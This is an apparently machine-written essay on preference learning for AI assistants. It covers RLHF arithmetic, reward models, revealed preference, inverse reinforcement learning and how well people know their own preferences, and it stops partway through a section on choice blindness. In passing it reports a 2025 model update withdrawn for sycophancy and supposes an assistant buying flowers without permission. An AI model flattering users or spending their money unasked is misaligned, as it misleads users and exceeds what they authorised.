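# Assumptions about user self-knowledge and consent in preference learning for AI assistants

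## How assistants learn what users want, and four assumptions behind it

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT starts out as a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict how a passage continues. To make it answer questions and carry out requests, developers train it further, which requires a measure of which answers are better. A program can check a sum or run code, but nobody has managed to write a rule for whether a letter to a landlord has the right tone, so developers rely on people's reactions. This practice is known generally as preference learning, which means using people's choices, ratings, words or behaviour to fit a model of what they want.

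The best-known form of preference learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides it into three steps. First, the developer trains a model that can follow instructions. The developer then collects human comparisons of the model's outputs and uses them to train a reward model, which scores outputs by how strongly people are likely to prefer them. Finally, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its outputs score higher. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and developers mix human judgements with judgements from other AI models in proportions that they do not publish. Lambert credits RLHF mainly with improving style and manner, the qualities that are hardest to specify in any other way.

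### From comparisons to scores

Preference data comes from annotators, whom a developer or its contractor pays to compare or rate outputs. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the one she prefers, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some of these scales have an even number of points, so she cannot declare a tie. Developers usually discard the strength of her preference and keep only which response she preferred. As Lambert points out, both responses may be wrong, and the less wrong one still counts as preferred.

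To get from winners to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives every response a score r and ties the probability of a choice to the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a gap of zero into 50% and approaches 100% as the gap grows. If 75% of annotators prefer A, the odds in favour of A are three to one, and the gap is the logarithm of those odds, ln 3, or about 1.1. Only the gap has meaning. Scores of 1.1 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 101.1 and 100, so a score by itself does not show whether a response is good.

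The formula also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If 75% prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the two score gaps add up to 2.2, and the model predicts that 90% will prefer A to C. Real choices may contradict this prediction, and if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can fit all three majorities.

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to reduce a penalty on each comparison, −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. With 75 verdicts for A and 25 for B, the average penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, falls to its minimum of 0.56 when A's score is higher by ln 3, and rises to 0.80 when A's score is higher by 3. Training therefore moves the difference in scores towards the value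 that reproduces the observed split.

In practice, a reward model seldom has a hundred judgments of the same pair of responses, so it has to generalise from features that many pairs share. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the risk that, when preferred responses tend to be detailed or polite, the model will reward detail and politeness everywhere, even where they weren't the reason for the preference.

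### From scores to behaviour

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last step. The assistant writes several responses to a prompt, the training system rates them using a set of reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The signals and their relative weights shape the assistant's final behaviour.

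Developers normally add a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with, because the reward is at best a stand-in for what they care about and training can over-optimize it. Let β be the penalty's weight, and suppose the starting model produces A and B equally often. The assistant that best balances reward against penalty then produces A rather than B at odds of e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). With the gap of ln 3 from the example and β = 1, the odds are three to one, the same as the annotators' split. With β = 0.1, they are about 59,000 to one, so the assistant almost always produces A rather than B, even though a quarter of the annotators preferred B.

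Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, considers a milder split, in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. She argues that training on the average will produce direct answers, which suit the 40% badly. By the same arithmetic, with β = 0.1, the model would give the caveated answer about once in 59 responses.

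### Judging for strangers and judging for oneself

Annotators choose between responses that they themselves will not have to rely on. They are paid, work from written instructions, and often judge responses to prompts that someone else wrote. Their choices at least partly reflect which response fits the instructions. Lambert lists as open questions whether professional annotators follow those instructions or their own values, and whether repeated labelling shifts their preferences. Gârbacea contrasts the few thousand people whose annotations typically go into a model with the billions who may use it.

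Users know what they wanted an answer for, which no annotator does, but they may be unable to tell whether the answer is true. They give some feedback deliberately, by rating a response thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by choosing between two responses shown side by side. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs ratings to teach its models. In the account quoted above, it said that an April 2025 update had added these ratings as an extra reward signal. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please.

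Other signals are by-products of use, so users don't have to state a preference or even know that the system is recording one. A user rewrites a draft, asks the same question again, closes the window, or comes back the next day. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trained its autocomplete model with a reward that goes up when a programmer accepts a displayed suggestion and down when the programmer does not. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company gives customers successive versions of the model behind its coding agent and combines their responses into reward signals.

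The two sources of data have different weaknesses. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that pleased him but should have worried him. An annotator's choice cannot show what any particular user likes, and it does not count as a user's consent. If an annotator prefers a blunt medical answer, that does not mean a patient has agreed to hear one.

### Models of a single user

A reward model that pools everyone's choices produces the same assistant for everyone. To fit the assistant to one person, developers build a user model, which is whatever the assistant stores or infers about that person. The simplest kind is a saved memory, a note such as "is vegetarian" or "prefers short answers" that the system adds to the language model's input with a new request, without changing the model's parameters. Like any summary, saved memories can leave out details, because a long history has to be shortened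 to fit in the input.

Deciding when a stored fact is relevant is harder than storing it. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators judged whether facts from users' conversation histories were relevant to particular prompts. They marked about 20% of the 3,973 fact-prompt pairs as relevant, while language models given the same task marked between 40% and 60%. An assistant that relied on the models' judgements would bring up a user's past two or three times as often as the annotators thought appropriate. However, the annotators were again strangers, and the users themselves might have judged relevance differently.

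Several methods from 2026 infer what users want from traces of interaction rather than from stated preferences. *HyperTrace* (2026) keeps competing hypotheses about the user's current goal and long-term preferences, and adjusts the weight of each as feedback comes in. *Learning Dynamic User Personas from Implicit Interaction Streams via Iterative Refinement* (2026) uses no explicit feedback. It criticises standard preference training for assuming that preferences don't change.

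*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) learns from requests for revision such as "make it shorter" or "show the derivation". It records the network's internal activations, the numbers the network computes while writing, for the first reply in a session and for a reply after the user has asked for changes, then subtracts the first set from the second. It averages these differences over a user's sessions to get a single vector v. When the same user asks something new, the method adds a small multiple of v to the activations, which pushes the new reply in the direction of past revisions. The user never has to describe their tastes or rate anything.

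All this depends on what Wang and colleagues call the implicit-preference hypothesis, which is that a revision request, on average, moves the reply towards something the user finds more satisfying, and that part of that change recurs from one session to the next. They acknowledge that the hypothesis can fail, because a follow-up may only continue the task, and averaging may cancel out a person's preferences if they conflict between sessions.

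The main test used 40 simulated users built from public LinkedIn profiles. A language model played each user through 60 conversations, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the profile and judged the replies on new topics. With Qwen3-8B as the assistant, the best version of the method raised the average Elo rating from 1364 to 1605. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model in different units, and a gap of 241 points corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. In a control with five of the users, a user's own vector beat vectors taken from other users by only 32 to 72 points, or roughly 55% to 60% of comparisons. If the two sets of ratings are comparable, much of the gain came from changes that suit nearly everyone. Language models played both the users and the judge, so the result does not show that any real person would prefer the replies.

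### What a score records

Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 75 pick A. Perhaps 75 firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B. Perhaps they all waver, and each would pick A three times out of four. Or perhaps 50 firmly prefer A and the other 50 have no preference and click at random, adding 25 votes for A on average. The Bradley-Terry gap is ln 3 in all three cases. But an assistant that always gives A would serve the group very well in the third case and let down 25 people in the first.

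The Bradley-Terry model therefore needs only choice frequencies, and it can correctly predict how often people will pick A regardless of what they were thinking. Treating the score r as a measure of what people want is a further step. That step is easy to miss because textbooks usually introduce r as a hidden "reward" or "utility" that choices reveal with some noise. They assume people are noisily rational, meaning that they pick better options more often and err at random. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, observe that RLHF and related methods all assume that a reward or utility function models human preferences well.

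Technical writers are often more careful than this vocabulary suggests. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process and the reward model as a proxy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that a score fitted to many evaluators' answers does not recover a neutral "human preference", because it also reflects how the developer sampled and combined those answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) places individual annotators' responses on a spectrum from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them. It argues that the field has no tools yet for telling where on that spectrum a given response lies.

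A developer can reply that she claims only that the reward model is a useful predictor. Lambert says roughly this when he calls the formula an approximation that often works well in RLHF. The reply is sound as long as she uses the model only to predict choices. It is not enough once she trains an assistant to raise the score, because she is then assuming that a higher score is better for someone. The mathematics of reinforcement learning does not show when this assumption is wrong. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) stresses that RLHF brings together costs, rewards and preferences, which are different kinds of thing. The energy that an engineer trains a controller to save has a fixed definition, whereas a preference may change within a week, but the optimiser treats both alike.

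### The four assumptions

A developer who treats a user's signal as what the user wants, and as permission to act on it, makes four assumptions. The first two, a settled preference and self-knowledge, apply as soon as someone interprets the signal as a want. The other two, independence and authorisation, begin to matter when the system measures, serves or acts on that want. Any one of the four can fail while the others hold.

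The settled-preference assumption is that the user already has a definite preference about the matter. Suppose a woman asks for a title for the slideshow at her father's birthday party, and the assistant offers one with a pun and one without. She knows she has no preference and says that either is fine. The product still makes her click on one to continue. She clicks on the one with the pun, and the assistant's model of her now includes a taste for puns.

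The self-knowledge assumption is that users can report their preferences correctly or reliably act on them. It fails for a man who has disliked noisy restaurants for twenty years without noticing. He blames the food or the company, keeps asking for "somewhere lively", and picks the loudest place on every list. His dislike is settled, the assistant did nothing to produce it, and he has told the assistant to book, but neither his words nor his choices reveal the dislike. Psychologists have studied at length how common such cases are.

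Independence means that the system measuring or serving a preference does not change it. Someone who likes to write short, abrupt emails lets an assistant draft them for six months, approving each one. By the end she finds her old style rude and prefers the assistant's. At every point she had a definite preference, reported it accurately and agreed to what the assistant sent. But the drafts helped form the taste recorded in the sixth month's data, so a developer would be wrong to read that data as proof that the assistant had suited her all along.

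The authorisation assumption is that if a user has or expresses a preference, the system has permission to act on it. Suppose a man wants his sister to have flowers on her birthday. The assistant infers this correctly, down to the kind of flowers, and charges a 60-dollar bouquet to the card it has on file. He never told it to buy anything, so he may be annoyed even if he thinks the choice was perfect.

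Designers of assistants that act on their own initiative know this problem, and some treat it as one more thing for the assistant to learn. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained such an assistant on simulated people and then adapted it to individuals through simple feedback. The 34 people in their study more often preferred the personalised version's responses, and their trust in it grew over several sessions. The system learns five kinds of preference, including timing, tone and "autonomy level", which the paper illustrates with "Always ask before purchases over $50". If the man with the sister had given that instruction, it would have settled whether the assistant needed to ask him about the bouquet. An assistant that infers the same limit from his reactions to earlier purchases is only predicting what he would allow, and the prediction may be right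 even though he has not allowed anything.

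## What a choice shows about what a person wants

A revealed preference is a preference that an observer infers from what a person chooses. Economists used the idea long before anyone trained an AI assistant on clicks. Earlier economists had explained purchases by the pleasure people expected from them, which nobody could measure accurately. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices instead, with no mention of mental states. He wanted to start afresh by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (*Preferences*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

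### Consistency and its limits

For this to work, a shopper's choices have to be consistent. Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference requires that if she buys basket x when she could have afforded y, she never buys y when she could have afforded x. The strong axiom extends this rule to chains, so if she buys x over y and y over z, she never buys z when she could have afforded x. Hendrik Houthakker proved that a shopper who satisfies the strong axiom buys as if she ranked all baskets and took the best one she could afford. The encyclopedia article *Revealed Preference* explains that, with a further continuity condition, some utility function represents her ranking. The proof concerns only the pattern of purchases, so a shopper can satisfy the axiom without enjoying anything she buys.

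The older theory used preferences to explain choices. Revealed-preference theory starts from choices and, according to *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, treats the preference ordering as a formal representation of them. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, attacked this reversal in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). He argued that the theory's axioms look reasonable only because we already take choices to express preferences. If purchases expressed nothing, we would have no reason to expect them to be consistent.

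In a later example of Sen's, a dinner guest declines the last apple in the bowl, though he would have taken one if there had been two. This breaks the weak axiom, because he chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second. He would like an apple but doesn't want to be the person who takes the last one, so his choices aren't confused. An observer can make them fit the axiom by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when another remains" as different options, but only by already knowing that manners matter to this guest.

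Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, argues that modern versions of revealed preference theory partly escape Sen's criticism, but that the criticism remains relevant outside consumer choice and markets. Much of what people ask of assistants also falls outside those areas. Someone choosing between two drafts of a condolence letter has no prices or budget to consider, and may choose based on manners.

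### Four premises

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, distinguish behavioural preferences, the ranking that describes a person's choices, from mental preferences, the person's actual attitude to the options. The standard approach equates the two. To infer from a user's choice of A that she wants A and will want similar things later, a developer must assume that she knew the options, that she chose according to her preferences, that any errors were random, and that she would choose similarly in new cases.

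Even in everyday choices, people may not know their options. A man walks towards a noodle shop, finds it closed and eats at the vegetarian cafe further along. Anyone who records only where he ate will conclude that he likes vegetarian food. The same problem arises when a user picks the first of two long answers without opening the second.

People also choose for reasons other than preference. In an example from Rubinstein and Salant, someone receives two candidates' files in alphabetical order and takes the top one. An observer concludes that he prefers the first candidate, but he ignored the contents and just likes to take the file on top. They also imagine a person with clear desires who always chooses what satisfies them least, because of some mental fault or a bad rule of thumb. His choices are consistent, but the ranking an observer would infer from them is the exact reverse of his own.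 Consistency therefore doesn't show that someone is choosing by preference.

A sensible person may choose in a way that leads her to pick one option over another she likes better. Suppose a traveller first rules out any hotel if another on the list has more stars and a lower price, then picks her favourite from the rest. She likes hotel C better than A, and A better than B, but B has more stars than C and costs less. If she is offered all three, she rules out C and books A, but if she is offered only A and C, she books C. Her first booking therefore doesn't show that she prefers A to C. Rubinstein and Salant prove that an observer who knows she uses this kind of procedure can work out both of her rules from her choices. They also recommend recording the order of the options, because many people take the first acceptable item on a list, and such a choice gives no information about the items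 further down.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the role of errors with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Because people tend to underestimate how long tasks take, he more likely wanted to finish earlier than he did. If people misjudged time at random, he could just as well have wanted to finish even later.

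Collecting more data averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose 60% of careful annotators prefer answer A to answer B, but a fifth of all annotators are so tired that they always choose B because it is shorter. A then gets 48% of the votes and loses, and adding more annotators doesn't change that. If the tired fifth chose at random, A would get 58% and win. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes this argument about annotators in distress, whose shared working conditions may push their errors in the same direction. Its parameter values are illustrative, so the size of the effect in real training data is unknown.

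The last premise, that she would choose the same way in new cases, depends on what the observer left out. Suppose a nurse cycles home the long way all winter because the short path is unlit. A model with no variable for light can only attribute her route to a fondness for long rides. It may predict her winter rides perfectly, but in June it will still recommend the long way, even though the short path is now light. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring preferences from travel, warns that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model omits.

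### What the noisily rational formula leaves open

Machine-learning researchers usually compress these premises into the noisily rational formula. It makes the probability that a person chooses option c proportional to an exponential of its utility U(c):

P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))

The number β stands for how reliably the person picks better options. At zero she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. If β is negative, she picks worse options more often than better ones. With two options, the formula becomes

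P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

which is the Bradley-Terry model with β written out.

Suppose a user picks A over B 73% of the time. The formula gives 73% whenever β times the utility gap equals 1, and many different pairs of values for β and the gap satisfy that.

| β | U(A) − U(B) | Chance of choosing A | The user, on this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | prefers A and chooses fairly reliably |
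| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | prefers A twice as strongly and chooses less reliably |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | prefers B and tends to choose against her own preference |

More comparisons would measure the 73% more precisely but would not distinguish these users. For one person in one setting, confusing the first two does little harm, since they rank A and B the same way. The confusion matters when people differ in how carefully they read. If two users both have a gap of 1, but one reads closely (β = 2) and the other skims (β = 0.5), they choose A 88% and 62% of the time. A model that sets β to 1 for both will estimate gaps of 2 and 0.5, mistaking the first user's closer reading for a stronger preference.

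Setting one β for everybody is nevertheless standard in RLHF, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes varying β so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less. When two responses have equal scores, a comparison with β = 0.2 pushes the scores apart one-fifth as strongly as a comparison with β = 1. The method needs a separate way to judge which comparisons are biased. And as long as β stays positive, a misleading choice still moves the scores in the wrong direction, though less strongly.

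The formula also implies that adding a third option never changes the relative odds of the first two. This is implausible when two of the options are nearly identical, though Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count it among the formula's theoretical attractions. Suppose a user picks a blunt reply half the time and a gentle one half the time. If the system adds a second gentle reply, almost identical to the first, the formula predicts that the user will pick each reply a third of the time. A user torn between the two styles will more likely keep choosing the blunt reply about half the time.

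A different problem arises when people can barely tell two options apart. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) compares a model in which people choose almost at random between such options with one in which they may declare them incomparable. If an interface requires people to pick one, it can record only the near-random choice and not that they found the options incomparable.

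*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that cycles of preference, which no set of scores can fit, arise when different attributes decide different comparisons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a case in which people prefer response b to d 98% of the time, d to c 94% of the time, and c to b 64% of the time. Response b shares a category with a fourth response, a, while c and d form the other category. The average log-odds of comparisons between the categories favour a and b, but the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are higher on average for c and d. The scores are fitted to an unlimited sample, so more data would not correct this reversal. The example does not show how often real preference data come close to such a case.

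### Inverse reinforcement learning

A single click gives little information about what a person wants, and many systems observe whole sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns points to situations and actions, and finds behaviour that earns a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A developer may want the reward function rather than a copy of the person's behaviour because a machine with an accurate reward function can achieve the person's goals better than she does, and can act in situations where nobody has observed her.

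In a common version the reward is a weighted sum of features. For a commuter these might be minutes travelled, tolls paid and changes of train. The algorithm guesses a set of weights θ, computes which journeys a noisily rational commuter with those weights would make, and compares the result with the real journeys:

change in θ ∝ (average observed features) − (average features predicted with θ)

If the real commuter pays 1 euro a day in tolls and the simulated one pays 3, the algorithm makes the weight on tolls more negative. It repeats this until the averages match.

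Matching averages do not guarantee the right reward. Suppose a commuter passes through the town centre, and we add 5 points to her reward for entering it and subtract 5 for leaving. If later points count as much as earlier ones, every journey that starts and ends outside the centre has the same total as before. She therefore behaves the same way under both rewards, although the second seems to show that she likes arriving in the centre. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the model, not from a particular estimator. Two rewards that produce the same behaviour produce the same data, so a developer has to add a convention, such as fixing the reward of one action, to choose between them.

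Some of this ambiguity is harmless, such as whether every reward is doubled. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments would remove much of the rest. But people are not perfectly rational, and this creates an ambiguity that may remain no matter how many environments we watch them in.

### Why the simplest explanation isn't enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only her policy π, meaning what she does in each situation, and any pair that satisfies p(R) = π explains it. The paper assumes the observer fully knows π and the environment, so he can predict everything she will do.

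An observer who knows a person's policy π still cannot rule out any reward function R, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and outputs π. If an assistant has to act for that person with only this knowledge, then whatever it does, there is some possible reward function for which its loss is at least half the worst loss any policy could incur.

One reply is that planners which ignore their reward are contrived, and that the observer should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Suppose a woman drinks tea every morning. She may want nothing, with a planner that just runs through her habits. She may want to perform exactly the actions she performs, and always choose whatever brings the most immediate reward. Or she may want to avoid every one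 of those actions, and always choose whatever brings the least.

All three explanations are absurd but short. Any explanation has to generate her policy, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each of these three consists of that program plus a few lines. A sensible explanation has to contain much more, because it must fully describe her wants and biases. For example, psychologists have found that irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible explanation would have to specify how much more. A rule that favours short programs will therefore favour the absurd explanations.

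Every sensible explanation of her behaviour also has a reversed version. In it, the sign of her reward is flipped, so that she hates whatever she seemed to like, and the planner flips it back before acting. Her behaviour is the same under both versions, and the reversed program is only an instruction or two longer.

In any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly, the absurd explanations are nearly as short as any other, and a reversed explanation is about as long as the one it reverses. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations must be longer than the absurd ones, because people's judgements about rationality vary and people have long failed to find a formula for it. The point about reversed explanations doesn't depend on this conjecture, and it is enough to show that we can't tell whether the woman likes tea by choosing the simplest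 explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people work out each other's wants every day and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and argue that nobody can deduce them from observed behaviour alone. On this view, a developer can infer preferences from choices if she first decides what kind of mistake a person can make.

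### Building in the mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, made that decision explicitly. Their algorithm allows for two departures from rationality, false beliefs and a disproportionate pull towards immediate rewards. To model the pull, they divide a reward's value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k sets the strength of the pull. With k = 1 and delays in days, 100 dollars now is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 55, so a person takes the 100. If both rewards come 30 days later, their values are 3.23 and 3.44, so she prefers the 110.

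In Evans and colleagues' main example, the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop. Alice sets out for the cafe but goes into the donut shop when she gets close to it. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. The algorithm calculates how probable the observed path would be for each of many hypothetical people, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, discounting and level of random error. It then updates the probability of each hypothesis by Bayes' rule. In one test, an agent eats donuts on two trips and at the cafe on one. A model that leaves out temptation implies that the agent prefers donuts. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that the agent prefers the cafe, because the one successful trip involved a detour.

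Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% also inferred a preference for the cafe, with a margin of 7 points either way. That is too close to an even split to show that most people reason like the algorithm. Another experiment supports that idea better. In it, 120 participants who had already seen the agent favour the cafe on earlier trips rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the best explanation of the new trips. Other participants, who had not seen the earlier trips, more often mentioned a false belief or a simple liking for one of the places.

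The method works only if the developer's list of mistakes includes the ones people make. It also assumes that the plan Alice makes from a distance expresses what she values and that her visit to the donut shop doesn't. The developer can't infer this from any path on the map, though many people would agree with it.

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the mistakes from data. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of a simulated person moving around a grid, then searched for the rewards that would make this learned planner reproduce the person's behaviour. To get around Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that they already knew the person's reward in some tasks or that the person was close to optimal.

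Each method's score was the reward a machine would collect if it planned to satisfy the inferred wants, as a share of the maximum. Across twelve kinds of simulated person, the network averaged 67% when trained to assume optimal choice and 80% when trained to assume noisily rational choice. Learning the planner from tasks with known rewards raised the average to 90%, and starting from a near-optimal planner gave 86%. Without that starting point, the score fell to 3%.

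That last version had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, but it predicted actions better. For an optimal demonstrator in new grids, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, against 64% for the version with the near-optimal start, so a developer who judged the two by predictive accuracy would have picked it.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the inaccuracy of a neural planner outweighs the benefit of learning someone's biases. Their results support this for people who plan without random error. For an optimal demonstrator, an exact planning model reached 98%, while the network trained on known rewards reached 87%. But for a noisily rational demonstrator, the same planning model reached 9% and the network reached 91%. The researchers could know the true rewards only because all the demonstrators were simulated.

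*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also relies on tasks with known rewards, and trains a model to infer reward directly from behaviour. Both approaches require someone to state what people wanted in the training tasks. This is easy when a researcher tells participants to reach a red square, but hard when a user asks for advice about a divorce. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that if the assumed model of choice is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may not be the person's own.

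Resource-rational models are meant to derive people's mistakes from a principle, so that no one has to list them. The principle is that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning when time is short. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour this approach because it gives more weight to decisions made after longer thought, and because it may avoid the problem that simplicity cannot solve. The reversed explanation would be improbable under such a model, because a person who reliably works against her own interests is not making good use of her resources.

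The developer then needs to know how much effort it takes a user to think through a choice. A user who accepts the default privacy settings within three seconds may not care about privacy, or may care a good deal but find forty pages of terms too much to read. If she would pay 20 dollars to avoid reading them, her click shows only that she expected to gain less than that from reading. To learn more, the developer has to measure the effort separately or make an assumption about it. Some mistakes may also have nothing to do with saving effort.

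### Assistance games

In the methods described so far, the machine only observes the person. In an assistance game, it also acts alongside her and can ask her questions. Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Abbeel and Dragan introduced the formalism in 2016 as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A human and a robot share a single reward function, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the situation s, on what each of them does, and on a parameter θ that represents what the human wants. The human observes θ at the start, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it and has to learn more from what she does.

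Since the human and the robot receive the same reward, the human has a reason to teach. A user who would normally accept a passable draft may rewrite one paragraph to show the assistant the tone she likes. Treating the edit as only a fix to that draft would miss what she was trying to teach. The robot also has a reason to ask before it does something that could greatly reduce the reward.

The value of asking depends on the assumption that the user knows θ. Suppose an assistant is 70% sure that a traveller wants a window seat. The right seat is worth 1, the wrong one is worth −1, and asking a question reduces the value by 0.1. If the assistant books the window seat without asking, the expected value is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If it asks and she knows the answer, the value is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If she doesn't know which seat she will enjoy and answers at random, an assistant that trusts her reply can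 expect −0.1, which is worse than the 0.4 it could expect without asking.

The definition of the original game therefore includes the self-knowledge assumption. The man who has disliked noisy restaurants for twenty years without noticing does not fit the human role. When he asks for "somewhere lively", the robot must assume he knows what he enjoys.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) relaxes this for a machine that observes someone who is still finding out what is good for him. In one version, the person chooses in a noisily rational way according to his current estimate of the reward, which improves over time. The paper requires his total error over T choices to grow more slowly than T. If the total is at most √T, for example, his average error is at most 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000. His later choices are therefore better evidence than his early ones, which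 may mislead the machine.

The model still includes a fixed true reward and assumes that experience brings the person closer to knowing it. This would fit a man who realises after five loud dinners that the noise was the problem, but not one who keeps blaming the food, however many of his choices the machine observed.

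## How well people know their own preferences

The self-knowledge assumption combines several abilities that a person may have separately: saying what they want, knowing why they want it, predicting what they will like, and recognising their own past choices. Suppose a man who asks an assistant to plan a holiday has only the first of these. He says he wants a beach, and he does. He believes he enjoyed last year's trip because of the sea, when what he enjoyed was his sister's company. He expects to love two weeks on the sand but is bored by the fourth day. A year later, he looks at the booking and can't tell whether he or his wife picked the hotel.

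Assistants depend on each of these abilities. Written instructions and settings pages work only if users can say what they want. A survey about which features matter to them works only if they know why they choose as they do. Users choosing between options they haven't tried have to predict what they will like. To confirm a saved memory such as "prefers short answers", users have to recognise whether it fits their past choices.

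### Knowing why

In the 1960s and 1970s, several psychologists suggested that people cannot directly observe the mental processes behind their judgements and choices, but cited no data on them. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) gathered evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* and argued that people have little or no direct access to these processes. In their best-known experiment, as Wu (2026) recounts it in *Aligning to Illusions*, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and they described differences in the stockings instead.

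Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people come up with such reasons by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a response like theirs. If the real cause is noticeable and plausible, their answer will be correct, but not because they have observed their own minds. Someone who says she left a party because the music was deafening is probably right, and a stranger would have guessed the same. Nobody reports liking stockings because of their position on a table, since hardly anyone thinks of position as a reason to like them.

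They also reviewed experiments in which people's behaviour changed but their reports didn't. In one, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides of snakes while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sounds were fake and stayed steady whenever a snake appeared. Afterwards, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who thought the sounds were irrelevant noise. Yet when the experimenters asked about their fear of snakes, their answers showed no sign that it had lessened. Their behaviour and their answers would have led to different conclusions about how much they minded snakes.

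Some dispute this reading of the evidence. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the review selective and argues that the data don't hold up when analysed for demand characteristics, the cues in an experiment that suggest to participants what they should say. It also objects to treating agreement between participants' reports and outsiders' guesses as evidence against introspection, since the two might agree because both are right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment are wrong about what people were introspecting on. A woman might correctly report that the right-hand pair struck her as softer without knowing that its position made it seem so.

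Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, their argument concerns the causes of a choice. A woman who can't explain why she took the right-hand pair of stockings still knows which pair she took, so an assistant can reorder it without an explanation. It needs one when the options change. If it relies on her claim that she chose the pair for its softness, it may recommend a softer and more expensive pair that she has no particular reason to want.

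### Recognising one's own choice

Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that psychologists constantly cited Nisbett and Wilson's article, but nobody had built an experimental research programme on it. As a remedy, they offered choice blindness, a method they had introduced a year earlier in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). An experimenter showed participants two photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials, he then used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice.

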